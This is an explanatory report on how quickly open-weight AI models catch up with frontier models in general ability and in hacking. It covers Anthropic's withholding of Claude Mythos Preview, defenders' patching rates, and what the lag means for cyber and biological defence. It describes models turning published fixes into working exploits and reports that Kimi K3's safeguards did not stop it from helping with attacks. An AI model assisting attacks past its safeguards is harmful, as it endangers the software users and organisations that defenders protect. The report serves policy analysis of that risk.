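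The result depends a lot on what counts as significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

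For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, scored 153.5. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out. By the looser test, it may have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, since its true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. A defender who must be ready in time should plan for the shorter lag.

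Epoch also found that the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This is another reason to think four months is a low estimate.

Epoch gives two more reasons the measured lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving the public scores. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and companies don't always release their best models. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months before selling it, the measured lag leaves out the three months when people with early access could already use it.

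### The lag on hacking

An index of general ability may be a poor guide to one dangerous skill, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst, and the hardest suited a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as a model released five months earlier.

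AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was further behind on long attacks.

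AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that the results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that two hosted models made in April 2026.

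Later tests suggest that catching up with those models took longer. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest hosted models. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning in September.

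These tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing, but half a year is a reasonable estimate for hacking in late 2026. Capabilities take longer to reach ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

### The falling cost of a capability

If nobody published the weights, an attacker would have to train a model, and the delay would depend on how fast training gets cheaper. Researchers disagree widely about this. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI put the figure at about 6-fold in December 2025, with wide uncertainty. In the same month, a researcher at MIRI estimated 16- to 60-fold for "catch-up", the fall in computing power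 needed once some model has reached the level.

If the cost of training a model falls by a factor of $f$ every year, it takes $\ln F / \ln f$ years to fall by a factor of $F$. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 50 million dollars' worth of compute, so the cost would have to fall 100-fold before a group with 500,000 dollars could afford a similar model.

| Yearly fall in cost | 10-fold in total | 100-fold in total | 1,000-fold in total |
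|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Catch-up matters most for a capability limit, because the person trying to get past the limit is a follower. Followers can copy published methods and, if the leader sells access, train on the leader's outputs. But catch-up estimates can overstate progress if the follower already used compute more efficiently than the leader. In Epoch's figures, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the training compute. Algorithms almost certainly didn't improve eightfold in three months. DeepSeek may have used compute more efficiently all along, in which case the same saving won't recur every year.

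The cost of using a capability can fall quickly too. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These comparisons use advertised prices, which include each company's chosen profit margin, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

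Even the fastest estimate in the table gives a delay of more than a year for a 100-fold fall, longer than the open-weight lag. The open-weight lag is shorter because a wealthy company pays for the training and then publishes the weights. A limit would last much longer if companies stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, although theft would then become a more important way to obtain the capability.

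### What Anthropic withheld in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer delaying a capability so that others could prepare. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. This kept all of the model's capabilities from the public, not just hacking.

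Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that could use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to open-source security groups. It warned that the defensive work might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

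Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, from industries including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

The first rival to Mythos Preview appeared after 16 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI counts both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has measured. According to Anthropic, Mythos was still the strongest model on two academic tests of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If so, withholding Mythos delayed very little. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still restrict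 its use.

An open-weight equivalent took much longer. Epoch reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best hosted models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That range runs from mid-March to mid-April, close to the announcement of Mythos, so the figure doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos.

Turning published security fixes into exploits is one skill that gives a better idea of the delay. Browser developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Anthropic had Mythos Preview try this on 18 Firefox fixes, and it produced eight working exploits. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 produced two and Opus 4.6 produced one. On 29 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases in this way, at roughly $1,000 each.

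The two tests differed, so they don't prove that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos. Still, less than seven months after Project Glasswing began, anyone could download a model with a skill at which Mythos had clearly outperformed Anthropic's other models.

### What defenders repaired

Large companies used the time to find flaws in their own software. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not report how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

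Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic pointed out that it was too early to judge, since developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

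By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, and developers had fixed 629, or 12%, about the same proportion as for the serious flaws in May. Many of the reports were recent, so some fixes were probably on the way. But at their average pace since April, about 21 fixes a week, developers would need another four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws.

Critics give a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, up just 15 since September. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a "staggering failure".

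Both numbers in that comparison are imperfect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the findings as every possible flaw the models suggested, before anyone checked it. The ledger also seems incomplete, because VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Any count is uncertain because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of how developers responded to reports, but it leaves out thousands of possible flaws that nobody reported to them.

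Checking the findings was a large part of the problem. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which saves Anthropic time but takes up the maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were minor.

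A shortage of people seems to have slowed the repairs more than a shortage of good models did. Businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code. Withholding Mythos for another six months would therefore have done little for open-source projects unless somebody also paid for more people to check reports and write fixes.

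Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws VulnCheck traced. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the delay worked, or that attackers had not yet had time to use the newest open-weight models. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April.

### When half a year is enough

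Half a year is usually enough to repair a single software flaw. Developers took two weeks on average to fix each serious flaw that Mythos had found. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found in October 2026 that flaws attackers were already exploiting typically take three months to patch. Even if those three months began only once a fix existed, fixing and patching would together take about 15 weeks, leaving 11 weeks of the half-year to find, check and report the flaw.

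However, the time between publishing a fix and installing it is becoming more dangerous. Mythos produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour of a fix becoming public, and the updated browser came out 18 days later. Developers can reduce this risk by sending users the update sooner, without delaying the AI capability any longer.

Half a year is too short for a volunteer project with hundreds of reports and few people to handle them, or for equipment that its owners can't easily update. The hypothetical water companies that needed 18 months to replace their control software would have finished only a third of the work by then. A stronger model will find flaws that Mythos missed, so defenders will need some of this time again after each major advance.

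Biological defences take much longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers needed many more months to make enough doses. Vaccines that work against many strains, one of the defences Toner suggests, are harder to develop. Screening orders for synthetic DNA requires less new science, but it protects people only if nearly all suppliers take part, and some may not until a law requires it. Governments can stockpile masks sooner if factories have spare capacity.

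The lag in biology may be longer than half a year. AISI says its results apply only to hacking, and a skill that depends on scarce data and laboratory practice could spread more slowly. Even so, the lag would have to be several times longer to give people enough time to build these defences.

Suppose the defences take five years and no company publishes a model with the dangerous capability. The cost of training then has to keep the model out of an attacker's reach for the whole period. If the attacker has 500,000 dollars and costs fall by a factor $f$ a year, the first such model must cost at least

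$$500{,}000 \times f^5$$

dollars. At a 3-fold yearly fall, that is about 120 million dollars, which a large developer could easily spend. At 6-fold, it is 3.9 billion. At 16-fold, it is more than 500 billion, and at 60-fold it is several times the output of the whole world economy. High training costs could therefore protect people for five years only if the slower estimates are right and every developer with such a model keeps its weights private.

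Governments can gain time more reliably by starting work on defenses earlier. Vaccine research and DNA screening don't depend on knowing which model will be dangerous, so they can begin years before anyone trains it.
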